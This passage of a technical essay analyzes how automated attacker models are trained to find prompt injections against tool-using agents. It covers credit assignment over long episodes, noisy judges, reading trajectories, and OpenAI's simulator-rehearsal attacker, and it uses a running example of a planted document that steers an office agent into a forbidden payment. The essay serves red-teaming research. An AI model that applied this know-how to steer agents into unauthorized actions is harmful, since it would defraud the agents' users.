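However, the bound isn't always equally tight. If the target often shows the behavior but in different words from the proposal model, the bound would be low even for a good prompt. The optimizer could then raise the bound by making the target more likely to use the proposal model's wording, without making the behavior more common.

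Burzyński and colleagues found that the method's success depended heavily on whether they trained the attacker on several behaviors or just one. When they trained it on eight behaviors together, the propensity bound gave the best results, with 60 percent success on new behaviors against Gemma and 63 percent against gpt-oss-120b. Training on one behavior at a time almost always led to a score of zero, and the attacker often kept refusing to write attacks. In one setting, they started from an attacker that no longer refused, but only one of three runs had any success. Making the groups four times larger didn't help either. Because they used their own weakened target as the proposal model, unlike Transluce, these failures may not apply to the original version.

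In principle, the bound extends to a whole episode. The environment's probabilities are the same whichever model is acting, so they cancel, and the correction becomes a sum over the model's own choices:

Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | hₜ) − log μ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

This sum tends to be more negative in longer episodes. If the average term is −0.5, then 29 steps add up to −14.5. Even if the proposal model made the forbidden payment every time, the bound would guarantee only that the target makes it at least once in about two million episodes. The attacker would also need the target's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

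### When the reward comes from an unreliable judge

A judge model can give partial credit, but an optimizer will also exploit the judge's mistakes. On Qwen3-4B, the judge that Hofer and colleagues used with TAP missed no real successes, but only 52.3 percent of the successes it reported were real. Its overall accuracy was 53.1 percent.

These figures imply that about 51 percent of the attacks succeeded, 47 percent were false successes, and 2 percent were failures that the judge caught. The judge therefore passed about 98 percent of the attacks. A pass raised the probability of a real success only from 51 to 52 percent, so it barely helped the search choose between candidates. TAP also stops when a candidate's average score crosses a threshold, so a false success can end the search before it finds a real one. The judge's scores from 1 to 10 may have been more informative than its pass-or-fail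 verdicts.

On GPT-5, precision was lower, at 29.4 percent, but the verdicts were more useful. Accuracy was 85.9 percent, which implies that about 6 percent of the attacks succeeded. An attack the judge passed was therefore about five times as likely to have succeeded as the average attack. Precision alone is a poor guide to a judge's value as a reward because it depends on how often attacks succeed.

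The same arithmetic is much less favorable when successes are very rare. Suppose a judge detects every forbidden payment but also counts 5 percent of failures as successes. With a true success rate of 0.24 percent, about 35 percent of groups of eight would appear informative, instead of 1.9 percent, but about 95 percent of the texts rewarded in training would be failures. PISmith's reweighting would amplify those false successes along with the real ones.

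Errors of that size are realistic. When Burzyński and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same responses, its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed 92.9 percent of the time. Different judge models agreed only 78 to 90 percent of the time, partly because some checked technical details more closely than others. A check on the final state of the environment, like AgentDojo's, avoids most of these errors, but it gives every failed attempt the same score.

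## Which of a hundred steps made the difference?

A single score at the end of an episode does not show which of the attacker's words or actions produced it. The difficulty of this credit-assignment problem depends heavily on how often the attacker acts.

### One planted text or many interventions

In the office example, the attacker model acts once, by writing the document. By the score-function identity, one episode gives the attacker this estimate of its gradient:

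ĝ = R · Σᵢ ∇log q(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th token of the document. If the document has 100 tokens, the sum has 100 terms, whether the target goes on to take 40 steps or 400. The target's own choices appear nowhere in the sum. They affect only R, which is 0 or 1 and so has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the episode is. For this attacker, a longer episode can make success rarer, but it adds nothing to the list of choices that might deserve the credit.

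Suppose the attacker controls a supplier's mailbox, and the target writes to it 20 times during a long reconciliation. The attacker model replies to each message, sees how the target responds, and receives one score at the end. Perhaps the third reply won the target's trust, the ninth nearly exposed the attack, and the other 18 made no difference. GRPO gives all 20 replies the same advantage, so it reinforces the ninth as much as the third if the episode succeeds and discourages both equally if it fails.

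*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agent episodes typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one bad tool call near the start ruins an episode this long, a method that uses only the final score penalizes all the sound actions that followed just as heavily.

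Nearly all the experiments on this problem train agents to do ordinary tasks, such as answering questions by searching the web. An attacker that intervenes repeatedly is also an agent, so the mathematics applies to it directly, but it is an inference that the measured gains would carry over to attackers.

### Why the noise grows with the number of choices

For a learner that makes H choices in an episode, the gradient estimate is

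ĝ = R · Σₜ uₜ, with uₜ = ∇log q(xₜ | hₜ)

Here xₜ is the text the learner writes at its t-th choice, and hₜ is everything it has seen by then. For an attacker, H is the number of interventions, not the number of steps the target takes.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a limit on how noisy this estimate can be. Given the history, each uₜ averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 and their slopes therefore add up to 0. It follows that terms from different steps are uncorrelated, since the later term still averages to zero once the earlier one is known. The average squared length of the sum is then just the sum of the average squared lengths:

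E‖Σₜ uₜ‖² = Σₜ E‖uₜ‖² ≤ C · H

where C is the most that any one step contributes. If R always lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it cannot make the sum longer, so

Var(ĝ) ≤ C · H

This is a ceiling, so it allows the variance to grow in proportion to H without implying that it does. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, get approximate proportionality by assuming more. If the final reward depends only weakly on any single term, and the terms are uncorrelated and about equally variable, then

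Var(ĝ) ≈ H · Var(R) · Var(u)

where Var(u) is the variance of one term. Going from 5 interventions to 100 would then multiply the variance by 20, and the attacker would need 20 times as many episodes to estimate its gradient equally well.

Both extra conditions can fail for an attack. One reply may decide the outcome, so that the reward depends strongly on that reply's term. Var(R) may also change with H. With a success rate of J, it equals J(1 − J), which shrinks as success becomes rarer. The estimate then gets less noisy in absolute terms, but the number of episodes needed depends on the noise relative to the size of the gradient, so this doesn't help if the gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

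It also matters that the total reward is bounded. If a judge model scored the target's response after every intervention and the attacker added up the scores, the total could grow in proportion to H. The variance depends on the square of that total, which adds two more factors of H, so the ceiling on the variance would rise with H³. Going from 5 interventions to 100 would raise that ceiling by a factor of 8,000.

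Wei and colleagues measured the relative noise of GRPO's gradient in two simulated control tasks that gave one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of each episode. When they lengthened the episodes 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, the noise grew roughly in proportion, rising 41-fold for a swinging pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for a simulated runner (from 144 to 4,032). At any given length, the runner's gradient was 4 to 11 times as noisy as the pendulum's, so a tester can't tell from episode length alone how many episodes an attack needs.

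### Subtracting what the learner could have expected

The standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, an estimate of the reward expected anyway. Because each uₜ averages to zero, a baseline that doesn't depend on the current choice leaves the average gradient unchanged. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline for every step. Suppose that average is 0.05, but by the tenth reply the target has agreed to the payment and the attack has a 0.60 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, GRPO credits each later reply with 0.95 before rescaling. A baseline updated to the current chance of success would credit the next reply with at most 0.40.

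One way to estimate which steps mattered is to train a critic, as PPO does. A critic is a second network that predicts the final reward from the episode so far. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a four-billion-parameter agent that worked in a command line for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 episodes per update, and the methods tied with 2,048. One version of PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These results come from one training run per setting.

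When episodes were longer, the critic continued to help at larger numbers of episodes per update. On the pendulum task, when episodes had 5 actions, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 when episodes had 25 actions and 65,536 when they had 200.

An attacker whose episodes are expensive would therefore have good reason to want a critic, but might not be able to train one. Wei and colleagues trained theirs in advance and showed it the hidden grading tests. A developer testing its own agent could supply similar information, but an outsider probably couldn't. A critic also needs successes to learn from. When Zheng and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on puzzles that took at least 15 turns, with a reward only for a full solution, the critic learned nothing useful and the agent ended up solving none of them.

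In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) improve the baseline without a critic. They compare the sum of the uₜ to a random walk, which wanders farther from its start the longer it goes on. At each token, they set the baseline to a weighted average of the group's rewards, with more weight on attempts that have accumulated more noise so far. They estimate this noise from the model's output probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation. On reasoning tasks with and without tools, groups of 4 attempts performed as well as groups of 32 and used over 65 percent fewer tokens.

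### Does a long episode have to be hard?

Theorists illustrate the worst case with a combination lock. At each of 10 steps, the learner picks one of 4 actions, only one of which is correct, and it earns a reward only if all 10 choices are correct. A learner that gets no feedback until the end has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to try. With 20 steps, there are about a trillion. The variance formula doesn't capture this difficulty, because when every attempt fails, the gradient estimate is zero and has no variance.

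The same lock is easy if the learner can see after each action whether it was right. It can repeat the actions it already knows and try the next one, so it needs at most 40 episodes for 10 steps and 80 for 20, even if every mistake ends the episode. The lock is hard because progress is hidden, and its length adds to that difficulty.

In *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved a much more optimistic result for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal strategy grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. This is consistent with the lock example because the number of episodes also depends on the number of states, and a longer lock has more of them. The learner in their setting can also see which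 state it is in.

The theorem guarantees an attacker very little, because a language-model agent is far from tabular. Its state includes the inbox, the ledger and the whole conversation, so the same state almost never occurs twice. The contrast with the lock is still useful. An attacker that plants one document and sees only the final ledger is in nearly the same position as the learner that gets no feedback until the end, although the attacker's problem is easier because many different texts may work. An attacker that exchanges messages with the target gets some evidence of progress along the way. Turn-level credit is an attempt to convert that evidence into a reward.

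### Credit for each turn

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on questions with short, known answers. After each tool result, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the record so far and computes the probability of the correct answer. This probability rises if a search turned up useful evidence.

Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls, plus a small constant. This is the gap that remains between the agent and the answer. The credit for the next call is

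δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or about 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, although the gap shrinks by the same amount. The credits for a whole episode add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of calls, so an agent can't earn more by padding the episode with useless calls. Since a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results, TRACE averages each call's credit with that of the next two. It then adds this average, with a modest weight, to GRPO's usual advantage.

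On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.2 percent before training, 30.0 percent after GRPO and 35.6 percent after TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6 percent. The smaller model's TRACE score fell to 32.4 percent when TRACE used the raw change in log-probability instead of the ratio, and to 28.9 percent, slightly below GRPO, when it spread credit over too many later calls. Tao and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

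To adapt TRACE to attacks, a tester could replace the known answer with the text of the forbidden tool call. After each intervention, a frozen model could estimate how likely the target is to write that call, which would give some feedback even when every attack in a group failed. But this estimate would be another surrogate objective. The frozen model may not respond as the target does, and the call may be improbable at the tenth reply only because it is not yet time to pay.

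Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent pick out its own important turns. When the agent's context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers critical. An agent could abuse this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question. It matches similar turns across attempts, such as two searches that return mostly the same documents, and applies these rules:

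- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, its credit rises above the normal bonus for cited turns.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no bonus.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, its penalty increases.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit raised an eight-billion-parameter model to 40.6 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for GRPO and 32.1 percent for the best alternatives. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit reached 47.0 percent, GRPO 33.3 percent and the best alternatives 41.4 percent. The test set had only 83 questions, so the smaller model's 8.5-point lead over the best alternatives is about seven questions.

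Much of the gain came from comparing attempts. When Yin and colleagues kept the citations but dropped the comparison, the smaller model scored 28.9 percent, barely more than with GRPO. When they kept the comparison but chose the citations at random, it scored 32.5 percent. The larger model scored higher with the original citations and no comparison (41.0 percent) than with random citations and the comparison (38.6 percent).

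Self-Credit multiplies GRPO's advantages, so it does nothing for a group in which every attempt fails. It also assumes that turns contribute to the outcome independently, which is doubtful for an attack built up over several messages. An early reply that establishes trust may be essential but useless without the right follow-up. Attackers would cite it in both successes and failures, so the reply would lose its bonus.

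### Telling a cause from a clue

A turn that often precedes success may not have caused it. Zhang defines a turn's causal credit by an experiment that restores the exact situation before the turn, continues with the original action in one branch and an alternative in the other, and compares the average rewards. If everything after the turn follows the same rules in both branches, the difference is an unbiased estimate of how much the original action helped compared with the alternative.

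Without such an experiment, we may not be able to tell from the written record even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, adapted here to an office. Suppose a hidden fraud check is on for half of all episodes. The attacker happened to send a polite reply whenever the check was on and a blunt reply whenever it was off, and every attack succeeded. Polite replies may always work while blunt ones work only when the check is off, or blunt replies may always work while polite ones work only when the check is on. Both explanations fit the record, but they imply different answers to which reply is better.

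A tester with a simulated office can run the experiment if the simulation can restore the inbox, the ledger and any hidden settings. Feeding the old conversation back to the model does not restore them. But distinguishing a 5 percent success rate from a 20 percent one takes about 72 episodes on each side of the comparison, so testing 20 replies against one alternative each would take about 2,900 partial episodes. A tester could first use a method that takes less compute, such as TRACE, to find a few suspicious turns, and run the experiment only on those.

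### Working backward from successes

Hindsight methods start from the episodes that succeeded and ask which actions are unusually common in them. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

If a certain kind of reply appears in 40 percent of successful episodes but only 10 percent of all episodes, attacks that use it succeed four times as often as average.

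But a language model rarely writes the same reply twice, so the counts for any exact wording are tiny and the ratio is very unstable. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups actions by meaning. A small encoder model turns each action and its context into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. The method compares the points from successful episodes with those from all episodes by finding how to move one set onto the other with the least total movement. This calculation gives every point a score, and two points' scores can differ by no more than the distance between them. Evidence about one action therefore also affects the scores of similar actions, and the variance of the scores can't exceed D²/4, where D is the greatest distance between any two points.

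This introduces some bias, because actions that look alike may not work equally well. The bias could be serious for attackers, since a slight change of wording sometimes changes a target's behavior completely.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, on seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 44.1 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for GRPO and 40.5 percent for PPO. With a three-billion-parameter model, the best version averaged 39.2 percent, compared with just under 35 percent for both GRPO and PPO. The extra calculation added less than 1 percent to training time.

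That best version worked offline, using a fixed collection of successes that the starting model had produced. This lets the agent keep learning when every new attempt fails, because the method can still reward actions that resemble past successes. An attacker would first have to obtain those successes. It could collect them from an easier target, but they might be nearly useless against a robust one, as the attacks learned on GPT-4o-mini were.

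### Changing the whole model instead of crediting its actions

Evolution strategies avoid the question of which action deserves the credit. Before an episode starts, the procedure adds a small random change to all of the model's weights, and the changed model then plays the whole episode. After many such trials, the procedure moves the original weights toward the changes that scored well. The estimate from one episode is

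ĝ = R · ε / σ

where ε is the random change and σ sets its size. There is no sum over steps, so this source of noise doesn't grow with H. The procedure also needs no backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues could train a four-billion-parameter model with 8 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 59 for GRPO.

They tested this on Sudoku puzzles in which the agent could fill at most one blank per turn and earned a reward only for a complete solution. They varied the length by changing the number of blanks:

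| Blanks | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 0% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Evolution strategies came out ahead only on the longest puzzles, which fits the theory. But the evidence is weak, because each test used 32 puzzles and the lead at 15 blanks amounts to four of them. Puzzles with more blanks also give fewer clues, so they are harder in ways unrelated to length.

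For an attacker, the main drawback is the number of episodes. Evolution strategies used 32 trials per puzzle in each round and GRPO used 8. Over 100 rounds of 32 puzzles, that comes to about 102,000 episodes for evolution strategies and 26,000 for GRPO. Total compute was similar only because evolution strategies skip backpropagation and the Sudoku environment takes almost no compute to run. In an attack, every episode also includes a full run of the target, so four times as many episodes could take nearly four times as much compute. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that compute-heavy environments weaken the case for their method. The method also can't learn from a round in which every trial fails, and it offers little to an attacker that plants a single text, because the gradient then has no sum over interventions.

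### A two-level attacker

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, trained an attacker that converses with a chatbot over several turns. They split the attacker into two models. At each turn, a high-level model chooses a guide, such as a topic and a style of questioning, and a low-level model writes the message token by token. In a conversation of 10 turns with 50 tokens per message, training the high-level model requires assigning credit to 10 choices instead of 500.

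The high-level model learns with a critic that estimates how much harmful content the rest of the conversation will produce. This lets the model value a harmless question that sets up a later one. Its reward at each turn is the harmfulness of the chatbot's response minus that of the attacker's message, as scored by a safety classifier. For the low-level model, the method estimates each token's contribution by removing the token from the message and scoring the exchange again.

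Belaire and colleagues report stronger attacks than earlier methods on several sets of harmful requests. But two features of the design would cause problems against an agent that uses tools. In its basic form, the token test keeps the chatbot's recorded response and changes only the message, so it measures how the classifier's score changes, not how the chatbot would have answered. The attacker also gets a score at every turn, which is possible because a chatbot's harm is in its text. In the office example, the target's emails to the supplier might look ordinary until it makes the payment, so the classifier would have almost nothing to score before then.

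## Can the attacker model read the episode it is trying to influence?

Suppose three documents fail in the office example. With the first, the target ignores the request. With the second, it copies the request into its notes but stops at step 34 to ask the user. With the third, it makes the payment but gets one digit of the account number wrong. All three episodes score zero, although the third document may need only a small correction.

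A success-or-failure score conveys at most one bit of information per episode, when both outcomes are equally likely. If 5 percent of episodes succeed, the average falls to 0.29 bits, and if 0.24 percent succeed, it falls to about 0.02. The trajectory shows where each attempt went wrong, so an attacker model that could read it might fix the account number instead of guessing at a new document.

A developer testing its own agent can record every step, while an outsider usually sees only what the agent sends out. Even the developer's log can have gaps. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so a decisive mistake may become visible only at a later step.

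### What does reading trajectories add?

The evidence comes from optimizers that improve ordinary agents, so its relevance to attackers is an inference. *GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimizer in which a language model reads sampled trajectories, describes what went wrong, and rewrites the agent's prompts. It learned much faster than GRPO, which used 24,000 episodes, and finished with a higher score. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading trajectories, because GRPO changes a model's weights and GEPA changes only prompts.

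Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, isolated the effect of reading more directly. They had a coding agent improve a harness, the program around a language model that decides what text the model sees. The task was to classify legal cases, symptoms and chemical reactions. The coding agent always saw the code and scores of earlier candidates, and the experiment varied what else it could read:

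| Also available to the optimizer | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Raw trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median candidate written with raw trajectories beat the best candidate written without them. Diagnosing failures in words, as GEPA does, was not enough by itself. In the same setting, GEPA's best candidate reached 40.2 percent, while drawing independent candidates and keeping the best reached 44.2 percent.

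A test on agents gave more mixed results. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read past trajectories, then edit the tools that a customer-service agent uses. On telecom tasks, with 30 trials per task, the edits raised the service agent's success rate from 29.5 to 36.75 percent. When the coding agent made its edits without the trajectories, the rate was 30.4 percent. On airline and retail tasks, the edits made no statistically significant difference. The telecom gain also disappeared in a test averaged over five different service agents, although the coding agent in that test had the trajectories only as files, not in its opening prompt.

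### How many episodes fit?

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

If W is the maximum input, r is the space needed for instructions, and L is the length of a trajectory, the number of complete trajectories that fit is

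N = ⌊(W − r) / L⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100,000-token trajectories and GPT-6 Astra's limit, N is 9, provided that the instructions take no more than 22,000 tokens.

Logs of that length are common. Raj and colleagues measured five sets of agent logs, and the last column here divides GPT-6 Astra's input limit by their medians:

| Set of logs | Median tokens | Complete logs that fit |
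|---|---|---|
| Who&When (multi-agent question answering) | 2,400 | 384 |
| AgentRx (retail service) | 7,200 | 128 |
| TELBench (online research) | 39,000 | 23 |
| TRAIL (research and coding) | 100,000 | 9 |
| MegaRCA-Mix (long tasks of many kinds) | 286,000 | 3 |

The MegaRCA-Mix token count covers the whole record of a run, including configuration files and the grader's output. Token counts are approximate because models split text into tokens differently. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token for its Gemini models. The median MegaRCA-Mix record is 1.05 MiB, or just under four bytes per token.

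Nine trajectories is not many for a search. Even distinguishing a document that works 5 percent of the time from one that works 50 percent of the time takes about 12 episodes per document, or 2.4 million tokens in total. A TAP run with 100 candidates would produce 10 million tokens if the target ran one full episode for each.

Reading also costs money. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Reading nine 100,000-token trajectories together therefore costs $18, while reading them one at a time costs $9. If the attacker model read all nine together before writing each of 100 documents, the reading would cost $1,800, before any discount for recently processed text. At the $8 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading one 100,000-token trajectory costs 80 cents.

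### Finding the decisive step in a long log

An episode's log may be too long for the attacker model's context window, or it may fit and the model may still use it badly. A larger window solves only the first problem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes a related distinction between long-horizon, a property of a task, and long-context, a property of a model.

The closest test of an attacker model's task is failure diagnosis, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods named the exact step in 35 to 50 percent of short trajectories and in fewer than 15 percent of long ones. On coding tasks that averaged 120 steps, seven leading models scored between 7 and 17 percent when prompted directly.

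Some of this decline would occur even if models read long logs well. A random guess is right about 11 percent of the time in a nine-step log and less than 1 percent of the time in a 120-step log. Longer logs also contain more mistakes that look decisive but aren't. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was critical. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the others.

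On the longest quarter of trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. Frontier models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the whole log in one prompt, it identified the exact step that caused the failure in 7.6 percent of cases and came within five steps in 19.9 percent. The same model reached 24.1 percent with a method that summarizes segments of the log, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps for a final judgment. The whole-log prompt already contained that text, so the model scored lower there because it used the information poorly.

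The correct answers are uncertain. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step only 40 percent of the time, and 38 percent of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but if trained people often disagree, a score of 24 percent is less poor than it looks. Zhang and colleagues caution that their longer and shorter logs come from different mixes of tasks, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of length. Du and colleagues (2025), whom Raj and colleagues cite, report that length alone hurts performance even when a model retrieves everything it needs.

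A model that chooses which parts of a log to open has a different weakness, which is that it stops reading too soon. On TRAIL, where the median log has 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 tokens of distinct text before giving its diagnosis. Raj and colleagues then prompted it three more times to look for evidence it had not examined. It read 24,000 tokens in total, and its score rose from 0.482 to 0.543, where 1 is perfect. When they only asked it to reconsider, it read about 21,000 tokens in total and scored 0.488.

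More prompting does not always help. On the short Who&When logs, where there was little left to read, the same treatment lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the pressure made it abandon correct answers. On the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix logs, the extra searching didn't help Opus 4.8.

Newer models may do better, though the ability to do long tasks may not carry over to diagnosing another agent's long log. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but it scored 0.498 on TRAIL after four rounds of searching, about the same as the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.505.

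An attacker model also has an easier job than these diagnosticians in one respect, because it knows what it planted. In the office example, it can skip to step 6, search for the forbidden account number, and see where it last appears. That would locate the failure in the episode where the target copied the request and then asked the user. It would help less if the target kept the number in its notes but decided not to pay without saying so.

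### What do shorter records lose?

The simplest way to save space is to keep only the most recent steps, but this works badly when the cause of the outcome comes early. In half of the *LongRCA Bench* runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28 percent more than 100 did. An attacker model given only the last ten steps of the office episode would miss the step where the target read the document.

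Keeping only the beginning of an episode omits the later steps. AT-AT's opening prompt includes the first 4,000 characters of each failed run, or about 1,000 tokens. If a 40-step episode has 100,000 tokens, each step averages 2,500, so the excerpt would end during the first step. The full AT-AT system can open the rest of the log as a file. When Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the full system with a single model call that saw only the excerpts, the telecom success rate was 30.5 percent, barely above the original 29.5. That version also couldn't inspect files or revise its edits, so truncation may not account for the whole difference from the full system.

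Summaries cover the entire episode, but their writer has to decide what matters before knowing what the next attempt will need. A summary such as "The target declined to pay" might be accurate and still omit the sentence that explains why. In the *Meta-Harness* experiment, adding summaries to the scores raised median accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Summaries are more useful as a guide to the original text. Qi and colleagues keep each step at three levels of detail. When their method inspects a step, it reads that step in full, the previous two in moderate detail, and everything earlier in outline. Replacing this layered history with plain truncation lowered average accuracy from 38.6 to 17.6 percent on two sets of tasks. But the same model scored 30.1 percent when prompted directly with truncated logs, so much of the drop probably occurred because the method's later stages depend heavily on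 the layered history.

Storing complete logs as files and letting the attacker model search them avoids discarding anything. In the harness experiments, evaluating a single candidate could produce 10 million tokens of logs, about 11 times GPT-6 Astra's input limit. The coding agent used ordinary commands to search and display files. Lee and colleagues found that, in the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round and consulted more than 20 earlier candidates. However, an attacker model that reads only part of the logs can miss relevant passages. It can easily find an account number, but it may not know what words to search for when the target grew suspicious for an unexpected reason. It may also stop reading too early, as Opus 4.8 did.

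The attacker model could save the most space by writing down what it learned after each attempt and carrying only those notes forward. Qi and colleagues tested a version of this on ordinary tasks by adding diagnoses of past failures to an agent's instructions for new tasks. Diagnoses from their own method raised success rates by an average of 5.7 points. Simpler diagnoses of the same failures, made by prompting a model directly, raised the rate by 3.9 points on retail tasks, lowered it by 3.0 on airline tasks and made no difference on coding tasks. A wrong diagnosis can therefore harm later attempts, when the attacker model no longer has the log that would have corrected it.

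They also gave agents a diagnosis of a failed run and had them try the same task again. Success rates rose by 10.8 points on average, but this overstates the effect of the diagnoses because some failed tasks would succeed on a second try by luck. Simpler diagnoses raised success rates by 9.2 points, so the better ones added about 1.6 points, a small return if an attacker has to pay for a careful reading of every failure.

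### Gradients through a long context

An attacker with the target's weights faces a version of the same limit in computer memory. Backpropagation uses the activations that the model produced as it read the text, so the computer has to store them until the backward pass reaches them. For a standard transformer, the memory required is roughly

M ≈ T · L · c · d · b

where T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, d the length of the vector that represents each token, c the number of such vectors each layer stores per token, and b the bytes per number.

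Consider a model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a plausible size for an open model with eight billion parameters. If each layer stores 16 vectors per token at two bytes per number, a 100,000-token trajectory needs

100,000 × 36 × 16 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 472 billion bytes

or 472 gigabytes, which would fill six GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The model's weights take up only about 16 gigabytes. The estimate assumes an efficient implementation of attention, which recomputes the table of weights between every pair of tokens instead of storing it. With 32 attention heads, that table alone would take 640 gigabytes per layer.

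Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing one vector per token at the start of each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The stored vectors take about 29 gigabytes and the layer being recomputed takes about 13, so the whole calculation fits on one GPU. Recomputing adds roughly one forward pass. With checkpointing, memory still grows in proportion to length, so a million-token trajectory would need about 425 gigabytes. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length.

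GCG mostly avoids this problem by optimizing the target's first reply. Since the earlier text is fixed, GCG needs activations only from the planted document onward. That stretch is short for a reply at step 7, but it is most of the episode for a payment call at step 35.

Reinforcement learning backpropagates only through the attacker model. If that model writes a 100-token document from a short prompt, training takes little memory. But if its prompt contains a 100,000-token trajectory from an earlier attempt, training has to process that trajectory too, so the memory estimate applies to the attacker model instead.

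## How do the strongest automated attackers get round these obstacles?

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that an attacker model had steered the company's Atlas browser agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps. Optimizers can therefore succeed in at least some long episodes. Several attackers built since then have also succeeded in episodes of dozens of steps, partly because they search better and partly because their designers gave them a smaller problem.

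### Rehearsing an attack in a simulator

The Atlas attacker drafts an injection while it is still reasoning and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker reads these, revises the text and runs the simulation again, often several times, before it settles on a final version. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures. Because OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outside users, its own attacker learns more from each attempt than an outsider could.

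OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning suits this search because it can work with a success signal that is sparse and arrives late. This is the best available reply to the claim that long episodes defeat optimizers, and the mathematics supports part of it. Reinforcement learning needs no derivatives from tools, and if the attacker plants only one text, a longer episode doesn't increase the number of choices that must be credited for the outcome, although success remains just as rare.

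Rehearsal can help with that. Suppose 5 percent of candidate texts work, and the attacker tests ten of them in the simulator before submitting one. It then has a 40 percent chance of finding a text that works. With rehearsal, 98 percent of groups of eight submissions are informative, meaning they contain both a success and a failure, compared with 34 percent without it. However, each rehearsed group takes 80 simulated episodes. The attacker could use those episodes to run ten groups without rehearsal, and three or four of them would be informative. Rehearsal is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker uses each trajectory to improve its next candidate.

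There is some evidence that attackers can get round these obstacles by learning from earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers that made the same number of queries to a target. The one that saw the result of each query before writing the next attack succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, especially when they had many queries. The test used short conversations in which the attacker tried to make the target break an instruction, so it doesn't show how well the approach works with long trajectories.

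OpenAI's account of the Atlas attacker gives neither a success rate nor the number of training episodes. It shows that an optimizer can find attacks that unfold over many steps, but not how hard they are to find.

### Training against targets that also learn

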